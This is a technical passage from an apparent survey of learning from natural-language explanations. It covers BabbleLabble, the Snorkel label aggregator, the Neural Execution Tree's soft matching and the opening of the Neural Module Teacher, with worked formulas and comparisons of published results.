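A function counts as correct if it exactly matches a translation written by hand. By these figures, only about three wrong functions remained in each task. The check against the labelled example removed fewer candidates than the pragmatic filters in every task, and only 12% of the candidates in the Spouse task, although it is the more intuitive idea. Many wrong readings in that task were apparently duplicates or too general to be useful, and a program can detect both problems without knowing what the annotator meant.

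Filtering cannot recover a correct reading that the parser never produced. At most one function per explanation survives, so the percentages imply that about 58 of the 90 explanations became correct functions. Hancock and colleagues attribute 4% of the failures to concepts the grammar lacks and 2% to human error, where even the correct function contradicted the annotator's label. The rest came from paraphrases that the parser did not recognise, so the system could have used most of the lost explanations if the annotators had worded them differently.

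### Merging conflicting votes

The system runs the surviving functions on all unlabelled inputs and records their votes in a matrix. The three explanations described so far give the following votes on their own examples:

| Function | Brady and Bündchen | Kane and Kane | Richards and Kirke |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "his wife" is immediately before person 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: the two names are identical | 0 | −1 | 0 |
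| C: the last words of the names differ | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Function C comes from a sentence about two men, Michael Richards and Gary Kirke, who did not attend an event. It labels them correctly but conflicts with function A on Brady and Bündchen, a married couple with different surnames. A simple majority vote would end in a tie.

BabbleLabble uses the label aggregator from Snorkel, which gives more weight to functions that seem more accurate. Let Λ be the vote matrix, with Λ_ij the vote of function i on input j, and let Y be the unknown true labels. For each function and input, the model has two indicators:

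φ_Lab = 1 if Λ_ij ≠ 0, and 0 otherwise

φ_Acc = 1 if Λ_ij = y_j, and 0 otherwise

The first records whether the function voted and the second whether it voted correctly. With φ_j as the list of all indicators for input j and w as their weights, the model is:

p_w(Λ, Y) = (1/Z_w) exp( Σ_j w · φ_j(Λ, Y) )

Z_w makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training cannot use Y, so it chooses the weights that make the observed votes most likely when summed over every possible set of true labels:

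ŵ = argmin_w ( −log Σ_Y p_w(Λ, Y) )

For a single input, the indicators for whether a function voted cancel out, because they are the same whichever label is true. This leaves:

P(y_j = 1 | Λ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_i w_i Λ_ij))

where w_i is now the accuracy weight of function i. In this model a function with accuracy α has the weight ln(α / (1 − α)), so a function that is right half the time has no influence.

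Suppose the estimated accuracies are 90% for A, 95% for B and 70% for C. A then has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and C has a weight of ln(7/3), or 0.85. The votes on Brady and Bündchen add up to 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35, which gives a 79% probability that they are married. The probability is 5% for the two Kanes and 30% for Richards and Kirke.

A program can estimate these accuracies without any true labels by measuring how often the functions agree. Suppose three functions vote on every input and make errors independently. Two functions with accuracies α₁ and α₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability α₁α₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂). If the first and second agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, their accuracies are either 90%, 80% and 70% or 10%, 20% and 30%. To choose the first solution, the method has to assume that functions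 are usually right.

BabbleLabble's functions provide less evidence than these three because each can only output one fixed label or abstain. Two functions that output "married" can never contradict each other, so the only conflicts that can reveal a bad one are with functions that output "not married".

The formula also has no term for how common marriages are, which can distort the result. Suppose function C is right 92% of the time. Labelling every pair "not married" would be equally accurate on this data, so C's labels would add almost no information. Yet C's weight would be ln(0.92/0.08), or 2.44, more than A's, and the probability that Brady and Bündchen are married would fall from 79% to 44%. Hancock and colleagues could partly compensate by adjusting the balance of classes in the training data, which was one of the settings they tuned.

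Functions that make the same mistakes cause another problem. In an extreme example from Ratner and colleagues, five of ten functions always vote alike and are right 50% of the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five identical functions are 100% accurate and the other five 50%. Snorkel can add a third kind of indicator for pairs of correlated functions. BabbleLabble has no such indicator in its formula, so it relies on the pragmatic filters to remove near-copies. If several annotators share a mistaken belief but phrase it differently, their functions may pass the filters and still make the same mistakes.

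Weighting the votes brings only a modest gain over averaging them. In Ratner and colleagues' spouse experiment, pairs had 1.4 votes on average, so there were few conflicts. Their final classifier scored an F1 of 54.2 with weighted votes and 52.8 with averaged votes. On the chemical and disease task, the scores were 45.3 and 42.0.

Recent systems still use this approach. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) describes a system that generates functions automatically and merges their votes with Snorkel. *SALUS* (2026) uses a similar model to find wrong answers in benchmarks for translating questions into database queries. Its functions draw on different kinds of evidence, and the average correlation between functions of different kinds is only 0.081. This makes the assumption of independence more plausible than for annotators reading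 the same news.

### Training the final classifier

The classifier trains on the probabilities from the aggregator. In Ratner and colleagues' method, a pair with a 79% chance of being married contributes 0.79 times the loss for the label "married" plus 0.21 times the loss for "not married". An uncertain pair therefore influences the classifier less than one on which the functions agree.

BabbleLabble's classifier is a logistic regression. Its features are words, parts of speech and grammatical relations around the two names and along the grammatical path between them. Hancock and colleagues also tried a neural network that reads the sentence in both directions, but it did worse on average.

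Using the aggregator's output as the answer, without training a classifier, gave an average F1 of 42.3, compared with 46.6 for the classifier. The classifier can use phrases that no annotator mentioned. In the Disease task, two of its most heavily weighted features were the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of" between the chemical and the disease, although none of these words occurred in the explanations. The classifier also labels sentences on which every function abstained, which partly makes up for the functions' strict matching. A later system, the Neural Execution Tree, relaxes the matching itself.

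### Thirty explanations compared with thousands of labels

For the Spouse task, ten graduate students unfamiliar with BabbleLabble wrote 200 explanations, and Hancock and colleagues drew 30 of them at random. The Protein explanations came from experts working with OccamzRazor, a company that studies Parkinson's disease. The table compares the F1 scores of classifiers trained from 30 explanations with those of the same kind of classifier trained on ordinary labels. The first row gives the score of a program that always answers "yes", calculated from the share of true pairs in each test set.

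| Training data | Spouse | Disease | Protein | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, always "yes" | 14.8 | 37.4 | 36.1 | 29.4 |
| 30 labels | 15.5 | 32.1 | 39.3 | 28.9 |
| 60 labels | 15.9 | 32.6 | 42.1 | 30.2 |
| 300 labels | 17.2 | 37.5 | 51.0 | 35.2 |
| 1,000 labels | 22.8 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 40.8 |
| 3,000 labels | 41.8 | 44.5 | – | – |
| 10,000 labels | 55.0 | – | – | – |
| 30 explanations | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 | 46.6 |

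Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels, so the fairest comparison is between the scores of 46.6 with explanations and 30.2 with labels. With 60 labels the classifier had learned very little, since always answering "yes" would score almost as well. The explanations helped a great deal in the Spouse task, where 60 random examples contain only about five true pairs. In the Disease task, however, they raised the score to only five points above what always answering "yes" would get.

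The claim that explanations are up to 100 times faster is based on the number of explanations and labels, not the time needed to write them. In the Spouse task, 30 explanations worked better than 3,000 labels, a factor of 100. The factor is 33 for Disease and 5 for Protein. If an explanation takes twice as long as a label, the time savings fall to roughly 50, 17 and 2.5 times.

With enough true labels, ordinary training outperforms the explanations in all three tasks. It overtakes them between 3,000 and 10,000 labels for Spouse, 1,000 and 3,000 for Disease, and 150 and 300 for Protein. Adding unlabelled text helps the classifier learn what tends to occur with the annotators' rules, but it doesn't correct the rules.

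Besides the 30 explanations, Hancock and colleagues also used labelled development sets to choose settings such as the learning rate. These sets had 2,796 examples for Spouse, 773 for Disease and 1,011 for Protein. The classifiers trained on labels were tuned in the same way, so the comparison is fair. But a user with 1,011 labelled protein examples could train on them directly, and judging by the table, this would give an F1 of about 57, ten points higher than with explanations. For Disease, training on the development set would do about as well as the explanations, and for Spouse it would still do clearly worse.

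Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, made this objection to weak supervision in general. They tested several methods on eight English datasets and found that, without correct labels for choosing settings, the trained models did no better than the noisy labels they had learned from. Training directly on the correct labels usually worked better than weak supervision once there were more than ten per class. Their experiments used RoBERTa, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, which therefore needs fewer labels than BabbleLabble's logistic regression. This makes the case for explanations weaker now than the 2018 figures suggest.

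Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the usual test datasets are too easy. On two harder ones, with 31 and 77 classes, a model trained on correct labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match weak supervision. On a third, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, it still did worse with all 200 available labels. Over 90% of the sentences in that dataset belong to one class. BabbleLabble also did best on an unbalanced task, Spouse, where 92% of the pairs are unmarried.

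Better rules increased the advantage. For a task about chemicals and proteins, Zhang and colleagues changed some keywords and made seven functions account for the distance between the two names. The functions' precision rose from 0.55 to 0.63, and the number of labels needed to match them rose from about 800 to 1,600. Annotators can easily include distance in their explanations. Majority vote was one of the two best ways of merging votes in these tests, so the quality of the rules may matter more than a sophisticated merging method.

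### Why a wrong reading can work better

Without the filters, BabbleLabble's average F1 fell from 46.6 to 31.2. Most of the loss was in the Spouse task, where the score dropped from 50.1 to 15.7, about what a program gets by always answering "yes". But replacing the parser with a perfect one, simulated by hand, raised the average only from 46.6 to 46.8 and slightly lowered the Spouse score, from 50.1 to 49.8.

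A perfect parser helps so little because the wrong functions that pass the filters tend to resemble the right ones. On average, their accuracy was within 2.5 points of the correct functions'. One explanation in the Disease task was that a word starting with "improve" appears before the chemical. The correct function checks for such a word, while a wrong one checks for the letters "improve" anywhere in the preceding text. Both were right 84.6% of the time.

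A function that departs from the annotator's explanation is sometimes much more accurate than one that matches it. In the Spouse task, an annotator wrote, "True, because 'husband' occurs right before the person1." The function that follows this explanation exactly was right only 13.6% of the time. When Hancock and colleagues replaced person 1 with person 2, accuracy rose to 66.2%.

The order of names in English probably explains the difference. Person 1 is always the member of the pair named first. In the invented sentence "Joan Smith's husband Gordon met Tom Reed", "husband" comes right before person 2 for the pair Joan and Gordon, who are married, but right before person 1 for Gordon and Tom, who aren't. "Husband" usually links a man to someone mentioned before him, so when it precedes the first name in a pair, the second name often belongs to someone other than his spouse. The annotator's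 reason may have been true of the original sentence but a poor general rule.

The 66.2% function came from a search, not from the parser. Hancock and colleagues started with correct functions, randomly changed one predicate at a time, and looked for versions that were more accurate on the test data. They found one in 57% of cases, so annotators' rules are often not the best available, even among close alternatives. The chance that an arbitrary misreading beats the correct reading may be lower than 57%, because the search could try several changes and used the true labels to choose among them.

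The aggregator can also depart from the annotator's meaning. If it correctly estimated the original husband function's accuracy as 13.6%, it would give the function a weight of ln(0.136/0.864), or −1.85. Each "married" vote from the function would then count as evidence that the pair was not married, the opposite of what the annotator wrote.

This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to find married couples, but it is a problem if the explanation states a rule the program is supposed to follow, such as a hospital's criteria for an urgent referral. A program that replaced one of the criteria with a more predictive one might get a higher F1, but it would not follow the hospital's policy.

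### Functions compared with features

Hancock and colleagues also used the same logical forms as features of a linear classifier, as Srivastava and colleagues had done with email. Because the parser stays the same, this comparison isolates the effect of using explanations as features rather than as labelling functions. It does not test Srivastava and colleagues' full 2017 system, which learns its parser and classifier together.

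| F1 | Spouse | Disease | Protein | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 50.1 | 42.3 | 47.3 | 46.6 |
| Features | 33.9 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 37.1 |
| Functions, perfect parser | 49.8 | 43.2 | 47.4 | 46.8 |
| Features, perfect parser | 39.2 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 42.3 |

Labelling functions did better than features by 9.5 points on average, mainly because they can label new training data. When Hancock and colleagues added unlabelled text, the classifier trained with functions could improve without more explanations. The extra text did not help the features, because a classifier needs labelled examples to learn their weights. Functions also let the classifier use a much larger set of other features.

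Parsing errors lowered scores more when the logical forms were used as features than when they were used as labelling functions. A perfect parser raised the average score by 5.2 points for features but only 0.2 for functions, and in the Disease task it put features slightly ahead. BabbleLabble's tolerance of parsing errors therefore depends on how it uses the logical forms, and a system that uses them as features has more reason to improve its parser.

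### How natural the explanations were

Annotators saw a list of the predicates that the parser supported, with a short example of each, so many of their explanations sound like instructions to a computer. One labels a protein pair "true" because "'Ser' or 'Tyr' are within 10 characters of the protein", and another labels a pair "false" because of two commas with fewer than 30 characters between them. People who had not seen the list would probably have written fewer such sentences, and the parser would have failed more often. The paper therefore shows that people can write useful rules in restricted English, but it is weaker evidence that a computer can use whatever reasons they would naturally give.

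The Disease explanations are further from ordinary annotation because someone unfamiliar with BabbleLabble translated them into English from Python functions that Ratner and colleagues had written for Snorkel. Their content had already been used as labelling functions, which may be why this task had the highest share of correct candidates, both before and after filtering. The Disease result also gives little evidence of how quickly a medical expert could write such explanations from scratch.

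The Spouse task allows a better comparison between English and code. Ratner and colleagues had biomedical researchers write Python labelling functions for the same task, with a total of two and a half hours to write them during a seven-hour day of instruction. Their average F1 was 30.4, and the best participant scored 48.7, slightly below the 50.1 that BabbleLabble reached with 30 explanations. The comparison is loose because the explanations combined ideas from ten students, while each researcher worked alone. Still, it suggests that writing in English did not put the students at a disadvantage.

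A harder case is a reason that people find obvious but cannot easily reduce to words and distances. Hancock, Varma and colleagues (2018) gave an example in their conference talk *Babble Labble*: "Alice beat Bob in the annual office pool tournament." Asked whether the two are married, an annotator might answer, "No, because it sounds like they're just co-workers." The grammar has no predicate for co-workers. The annotator would have to work out which words gave that impression, perhaps "office", and offer a rule about them, even though plenty of married people work in the same office.

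## Matching rules approximately: the Neural Execution Tree

BabbleLabble applies a rule only where its conditions hold exactly. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree*, found that such rules are precise but rarely apply, because people explain single examples very specifically. For example, one explanation for labelling a restaurant review that mentions "a very fair price for NYC" as positive about the price is "the word price is directly preceded by fair". The resulting rule also matches "It has delicious food with a fair price". But it does not match "a reasonable price", which uses another adjective, or "Decent sushi at a fair enough price", where "enough" separates the two words.

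The Neural Execution Tree (NExT) still translates each explanation into a logical form. It then gives every input a score between 0 and 1 for how nearly the conditions hold, which is called soft matching. BabbleLabble uses strict matching.

### Precise rules that rarely apply

Crowd workers wrote explanations for four datasets. Two are for relation extraction: TACRED, which has over 100,000 sentences and 42 labels, and a smaller collection from a 2010 competition called SemEval. The other two contain reviews of restaurants and laptops, and the task is to decide whether a review is positive, negative or neutral about a given term, such as "price". The table shows how the strict rules did on their own.

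| Strict rules only | TACRED | SemEval | Restaurant | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 170 | 203 | 45 | 40 |
| Precision | 83.2 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 90.0 |
| Recall | 13.6 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| F1 | 23.3 | 33.9 | 7.7 | 13.1 |

Human judges found that the parser had translated between 84% and 95% of the explanations correctly, so it isn't the main cause of the low recall. Wang and colleagues think recall is low because people add detailed conditions to make sure they cover every aspect of the example. One worker, explaining how a TACRED sentence gives a man's nationality, wrote that "is a" comes right before the nationality and "citizen" right after it. A strict version of this rule would miss "became a Pakistani citizen".

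The experiment may have encouraged this habit, because the workers saw a list of predicates, as in BabbleLabble. NExT's list includes "directly", "within" and "at most".

### Training the parser on labelled examples

BabbleLabble leaves the choice between readings to filters, but NExT's parser learns to choose. It uses a combinatory categorial grammar, which assigns each word a piece of meaning and a category that determines what the word can combine with. For a candidate logical form f, the vector φ(f) counts how often the parser used each way of combining words to build it. With θ as the learned weights, the probability of f given the explanation e is:

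P_θ(f | e) = exp(θ · φ(f)) / Σ_f′ exp(θ · φ(f′))

The sum runs over all candidate readings of e. Nobody has marked the right one, so training relies on the example x that the explanation came from and its label y. It maximises:

L_parser = Σ_i log Σ_{f : f(x_i) = 1 and h(f) = y_i} P_θ(f | e_i)

Here h(f) is the label that goes with f. The inner sum adds up the probabilities of all readings that are true of the example and give it the right label.

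Suppose the parser has three readings of the explanation about the fair price. It gives probability 0.3 to "fair" immediately before "price", 0.5 to "price" immediately before "fair", and 0.2 to "fair" anywhere before "price". The first and third are true of the review, so the inner sum is 0.5. Training raises this sum by taking probability away from the second reading. BabbleLabble's semantic filter also checks whether each reading is true of its example, but NExT learns from the check, so a mistake on one explanation affects how the parser interprets others with similar grammar.

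The first and third readings both pass the check, so NExT keeps whichever has the higher probability after training on all the explanations.

### Four modules

NExT breaks the chosen logical form into a tree of operations and runs each one with one of four modules.

The string matching module looks for a phrase from the explanation, called the query. For each word in the input, it considers several windows of text, such as the word alone, with the word before it, and with the word after it. A neural network turns each window and the query into vectors. The score of word i is:

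s_i = Σ_j v_j cos(z_ij D, z_q D)

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Here z_ij is the vector for the jth window around the word, and z_q is the vector for the query. The learned matrix D makes some dimensions of the vectors count more than others, and the learned weights v_j do the same for the windows. The windows help with phrases of several words, as in the paper's example where "chief executive of" matches "executive director of".

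The soft counting module handles distances. It gives a score of 1 if the condition holds and a fixed lower score, μ, if the word is slightly too far away. A later question-answering system instead uses a score that falls gradually with distance. The deterministic module handles positions such as left and right, and returns only 0 or 1, since a word can't be partly to the left of another.

The logical module combines the results. Within a clause, it multiplies each word's string score by its position and distance scores and takes the highest product. It joins clauses with these formulas, where p is a clause's score:

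p₁ and p₂ = max(p₁ + p₂ − 1, 0)

p₁ or p₂ = min(p₁ + p₂, 1)

not p = 1 − p

The table applies the fair-price rule to "Decent sushi at a fair enough price". The scores are invented for illustration, with μ set to 0.5 for a word one place too far away.

| Word | Similarity to "fair" | Left of "price" | Distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sushi | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
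| at | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| fair | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| enough | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| price | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest product is 0.5, so the sentence matches the rule with that score, whereas a strict rule would have abstained. "A reasonable price" might score 0.7, because "reasonable" is in the right place but only similar to "fair".

If the annotator had added "and the word 'not' does not occur before price", and the closest word to "not" had a similarity of 0.1, this clause would score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the whole rule would score 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4. If the annotator had instead written "fair or cheap", and the clause about "cheap" scored 0.2, the rule would score 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

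When every score is 0 or 1, the formulas give the same results as ordinary logic. For scores in between, they can be surprisingly strict or lenient. Two clauses that each score 0.5 give 0 when joined by "and" but 1 when joined by "or". Five clauses joined by "and" give 0 even if each scores 0.8. A rule with many conditions can therefore remain hard to satisfy after softening, even though the rules were softened because explanations were too specific.

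### Learning what counts as similar

The string matcher gets its first training from an artificial task. The program picks random phrases from the training text, and the matcher has to locate each phrase in its sentence. This teaches it to find wording that is the same or nearly the same, but Wang and colleagues note that "good" would still have a relatively low similarity to "great". They therefore add a second objective that uses the phrases in the explanations. For a phrase q, it minimises:

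L_sim = max_{q₁ ∈ Q₊} (τ − cos(q, q₁))₊² + max_{q₂ ∈ Q₋} (cos(q, q₂))₊²

Q₊ contains phrases from explanations with the same label as q, and Q₋ contains those from explanations with other labels. The cosines compare the phrases' vectors after they are multiplied by D, and the subscript + replaces negative values with 0. The first term pulls q towards the least similar phrase with the same label until their similarity reaches τ. The second term pushes q away from the most similar phrase with a different label.

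The objective treats words as more similar when they support the same label, even if their meanings differ. One annotator gave a positive label because "vibrant" and "eye-pleasing" follow the word "decor", so the objective pulls "vibrant" towards "fair", which also supports a positive label. This helps predict the label, but anyone who wrote a rule about fair prices would not expect "vibrant" to be a near match.

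### Training the classifier and the matcher together

NExT first applies the strict rules and treats the inputs they label as correctly labelled. For every other input, it finds the rule with the highest soft score, u, and uses that rule's label as a pseudo-label, meaning a label that a program has guessed. The pseudo-labels in a batch then get these weights:

ω_j = exp(θ_t u_j) / Σ_k exp(θ_t u_k)

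θ_t is a setting that controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *NERO*, describe an earlier soft-matching system from an overlapping team, which uses a value of 10. With this value, a sentence that matches with a score of 0.7 gets about seven times the weight of one with 0.5. The weights in a batch always add up to 1, so they show only which matches are better than others. If no sentence in the batch matches any rule well, the best of the poor matches still gets the most weight.

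The classifier is a neural network, and its loss on the pseudo-labels is:

L_u = −Σ_j ω_j log p(y_j | x_j)

The full objective adds this to the loss on the strict matches, L_a, and to the string matcher's own loss, L_string, which covers both the phrase-finding task and L_sim:

L_total = L_a + α L_u + β L_string

For TACRED, α is 0.7 and β is 0.2. Each training step takes 50 strictly matched sentences and 100 others, computes new pseudo-labels with the current matcher, and then updates both the classifier and the matcher. A sentence's pseudo-label can therefore change during training.

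People rarely explain why a sentence expresses no relation, so NExT assigns that label when the entropy of the classifier's prediction is below a threshold, according to the paper. "Below" is presumably a slip for "above", since low entropy means the classifier is confident, and NERO assigns the label to its least certain predictions.

NExT has no label aggregator. A rule with a score of 0.7 sets the label even if three others with scores of 0.6 give a different one, and the system never estimates which rules are accurate. If a rule is usually wrong, like the one about "husband" before person 1, NExT still accepts its strict matches as true labels and then looks for similar sentences.

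### Results on relations and reviews

The table compares F1 scores. The rows that mention a classifier all use the same design as NExT's, so the differences come from the training data. The row for unlabelled text shows the best of several methods that start from the strict matches and then train a model on the remaining text without using the rules again.

| Method | TACRED | SemEval | Restaurant | Laptop |
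|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data programming with strict rules | 30.8 | 43.9 | 71.2 | 61.5 |
| Classifier, labels collected in the same time | 30.4 | 54.1 | 71.4 | 52.0 |
| Classifier, strict matches | 41.4 | 58.0 | 71.1 | 56.2 |
| Strict matches plus unlabelled text | 41.7 | 61.7 | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| NExT with strict string matching | 41.8 | 54.6 | 71.2 | 57.0 |
| NExT with strict counting | 44.6 | 63.2 | 75.6 | 62.4 |
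| NExT | 45.6 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |

With soft matching, NExT scored 4.2 points higher on TACRED and 5.5 higher on SemEval than the same classifier trained on strict matches. On TACRED, soft matching raised precision from 43.8% to 49.2%, a larger gain than in recall, where the main improvement was expected. Most of the increase in recall came from training a classifier at all. The strict rules found 13.6% of the relations, while a classifier trained on their matches found 39.4% because it had learned from other words in those sentences. Soft matching raised this to 42.4%.

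Nearly all of NExT's advantage depends on the approximate string matcher. With strict string matching, the TACRED score fell to 41.8, almost the same as the ordinary classifier's. Strict counting lowered scores by at most one point on any dataset, so enforcing annotators' exact distances apparently did less harm than enforcing their exact words. Removing the objective that groups phrases by label also lowered the score, to 42.5 on TACRED and from 63.5 to 56.2 on SemEval.

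In Wang and colleagues' comparison, data programming, the approach behind BabbleLabble, did surprisingly badly on the relation datasets. On TACRED it scored 30.8, more than ten points below a classifier that accepted only the strict matches. When Zhou and colleagues used their own rules for TACRED, data programming scored 39.7 and the plain classifier 38.8. Their rules rarely conflicted, so merging votes made little difference. The score of 30.8 may therefore reflect Wang and colleagues' setup more than a weakness of the approach.

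On the reviews, data programming's precision and recall hardly changed between runs, or when the number of restaurant explanations rose from 45 to 75, as one would expect if it labeled nearly every term positive. If it did, scores of 71.2 for restaurants and 61.5 for laptops can be reached with almost no understanding of the text. NExT scored 4.6 points higher on restaurants and 1.3 points higher on laptops.

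On Laptop, the difference between NExT and its nearest competitor, Mean Teacher, is too small to show which is better. Mean Teacher, which trains a model to give similar answers to slightly altered versions of the same input, scored 62.1, and both methods' scores varied by about two points between runs. With 70 explanations instead of 40, NExT reached 65.5, but Mean Teacher reached 64.7 using only ordinary labels collected in the same time.

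### What an explanation is worth in labels

Workers took about twice as long to give a label with an explanation as to give a label alone. With equal annotation time, NExT beat the ordinary classifier by 15 points on TACRED and by 4 to 11 points on the other datasets. On the reviews, training on unlabelled text as well can close much of this gap. Mean Teacher, which does this, scored 74.1 on Restaurant using labels collected in the same annotation time, less than two points behind NExT.

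On TACRED, 170 explanations gave about the same performance as 2,500 labels. Each explanation therefore replaced about 15 labels, or roughly seven after allowing for the extra time an explanation takes.

People may not need to write explanations to get this benefit. For NERO, a program collected phrases that often occur between two names, and annotators only had to label each phrase with the relation it expressed or reject it. This took 0.30 minutes per rule, compared with 0.35 minutes to label a sentence. With 270 rules, NERO scored 51.3 on TACRED, higher than NExT with 170 explanations, but NExT did better on SemEval. The comparison isn't exact, because the rules differ in number as well as origin. When the useful reasons are mostly short phrases, picking them from a list may be more efficient than writing them out, although a list of frequent phrases can't include reasons that are rare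 or combine several conditions.

Soft matching also helped less with a stronger classifier. Wang and colleagues repeated the Restaurant test with BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. With 45 explanations, BERT scored 79.9 using only the strict matches and 81.4 with NExT, a gain of 1.5 points compared with 4.7 for the original classifier. With 75 explanations, NExT reached 82.0, not far below the 85 BERT scored when trained on all the labelled data.

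### Adding facts to a question-answering system

Wang and colleagues also tried NExT on questions such as "Which country is X in?", whose answers require combining several sentences. They added it to *NLProlog* (2019), a system by Weber, Minervini and colleagues. NLProlog extracts pairs of names from sentences and treats the surrounding text as the relation between them. It then builds a chain of facts that leads to an answer. Two relations can match if their wording is similar, as with "is located in" and "lies in". NLProlog scores a chain by multiplying the similarity scores or taking the lowest, which is less strict than NExT's "and". Five matches of 0.8 would give 0.33 when multiplied or 0.8 when taking the lowest, while NExT's "and" would give 0.

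The researchers chose three relations ("located in", "capital of" and "next to") and explained 21 sentences that expressed them. They also wrote five logical rules, for example that if X is in Y and Y is in Z, then X is in Z. Strict matching found 103 facts in about 128,000 sentences. Adding these to NLProlog lowered its accuracy from 74.57% to 74.40%. Adding soft matches as well raised accuracy to 74.74% with a score threshold of 0.3, 75.26% with 0.2, and 75.60% with 0.1. The 0.1 threshold added 832 facts.

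The total gain of about one percentage point is very small. The test has 194 questions and the figures are averages of three runs, so they correspond to 434 and 440 correct answers out of 582, or two more per run. *NLProlog* itself gives an accuracy of 77.84% on these questions, so the difference between the published result and Wang and colleagues' rerun is three times as large as the gain. The steady rise as they added more soft matches is mildly encouraging, but part of it may come from the five handwritten rules.

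### Matches that the author would reject

A softened rule covers more text, including cases its author never had in mind. The search tool in *SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025), for example, accepts any word whose vector is close enough to that of the search word. In the English Wikipedia, an exact search for "homemade bombs" finds 107 passages, while the soft search finds 1,473, including ones about "home-made grenades", which someone looking for dangerous material would probably want. But a soft search for "John was born in" also returns "Edward had died in", because word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and "born" and "died" both tend to appear between a name and a date.

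A rule about a "fair price" could match "a steep price" for the same reason. NExT can learn to distinguish "fair" from "steep" if an annotator has used "steep" to explain a negative label, but 45 explanations are too few to include many of the words it needs to distinguish.

NERO's results on TACRED give an idea of how many matches are wrong. Its strict rules had a precision of 85.0% and a recall of 11.4%. When Zhou and colleagues used the soft matcher alone to label the test sentences, precision was 45.6% and recall 45.2%. The classifier trained with the matcher's help reached 54.0% precision and 48.9% recall. Using BERT, a more powerful language model, as the matcher did not solve the problem, because it gave high scores to nearly all pairs of rules and sentences and so could not separate good matches from bad ones.

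These figures don't measure whether a rule's author would agree with its matches. For example, a rule about a "chief executive" might match an "executive director" and correctly identify someone who works for the organisation. That match would be scored as correct under the dataset's labels even if the author wanted only people who run a company.

Vacareanu, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Best of Both Worlds*, reduce this risk by trying strict matching first and using soft matching only when no rule matches exactly. Their program generates rules from example sentences instead of explanations. On a set of news articles with one example per relation, strict rules had 77.5% precision but only 1.5% recall. Soft matching raised recall to 12.3% and lowered precision to 20.8%. Trying strict rules first gave slightly better results than soft matching alone, with 22.2% precision and 13.5% recall.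 Most answers still came from the soft matcher because the strict rules matched so few sentences.

Their study also suggests that general rules need stricter matching than rules that describe a single example in detail. Two experts each spent up to two hours improving the rules for identifying a company's parent company. They replaced some very specific rules with general ones, such as one for "subsidiary of". This raised F1 for the relation from 15.6 to 19.4 for one expert and 19.8 for the other. But general rules resemble many more sentences, so the matcher accepted too many. When Vacareanu and colleagues required a higher similarity score for this relation, F1 rose to 31.8 and 34.0.

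The experts' changes took effect without retraining because this system still applies its rules when it labels a new sentence. NExT uses its rules only during training, so if an annotator finds that "fair" has been matching "steep", correcting the rule does not change the classifier until someone retrains it.

Some recent systems compare meanings in a more structured way or return to strict rules. *RIMRULE* (2026) chooses which rules a language model should follow when it uses software tools. Comparing whole sentences by general similarity handled fine distinctions between rules poorly, so it first converts both the rules and the situation into a fixed set of fields. In *RuleChef* (2026), language models write strict text patterns that people can edit, and false matches guide later revisions. One pattern for dates was right in 95% of 362 matches, while a list of named institutions was right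 in only 47% of 30 matches. A person can read that list and delete the entries that cause mistakes, which is much harder to do with a learned similarity score.

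## Answering questions from explanations: the Neural Module Teacher

BabbleLabble and NExT mostly use explanations to choose a label from a fixed list. *Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses explanations to train a model that answers questions about a passage. The paper's Neural Module Teacher turns each explanation into a program that can answer similar questions. An ordinary question-answering model then trains on the programs' answers.

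The main test of the Neural Module Teacher uses *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a collection of 107,785 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a span, meaning a stretch of consecutive words from the passage, and any span could be correct because *SQuAD* provides no list of possible answers. A passage of 100 words has 5,050 spans, whereas BabbleLabble's spouse task has two labels.

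The questions also have no marked names. A rule about the Ridsdale sentence can mention "person 2" because the dataset marks a person 2 in every sentence. A question about a funeral and a question about a declaration of independence share no such label, so the program has to find which word in the new question corresponds to "funeral".

Finally, each explanation covers very few questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues told the workers who wrote SQuAD's questions to use their own words, and disabled copying and pasting. In a sample of 192 questions, 64.1% differed in sentence structure from the sentence containing the answer, and 33.3% used a synonym for an important word. Rules that look for exact words and distances fail on many such questions. 52 of Ye and colleagues' explanations strictly matched only 766 of the more than 80,000 questions in SQuAD's training set, less than 1%.

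### Explanations with variables

One of the paper's examples is the question "When was Queen Victoria's funeral held?" The answer is the date in the passage "Her funeral was held on Saturday, 2 February". The explanation begins, "X is 'funeral'. Y is 'held'", then describes where these phrases occur. In the question, X follows "when was" within four words, and Y comes directly after X. In the passage, X is at most three words to the left of Y, Y is at most two words before the answer, and "on" comes directly before the answer. Because the question starts with "when", the answer should be a date.

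X and Y are variables, so a new question can fill them with different phrases. The other statements are rules about X and Y. For "When was independence declared?", X becomes "independence" and Y becomes "declared". The sentence "Independence was declared on 24 September 1973" satisfies every rule, so the program returns that date.

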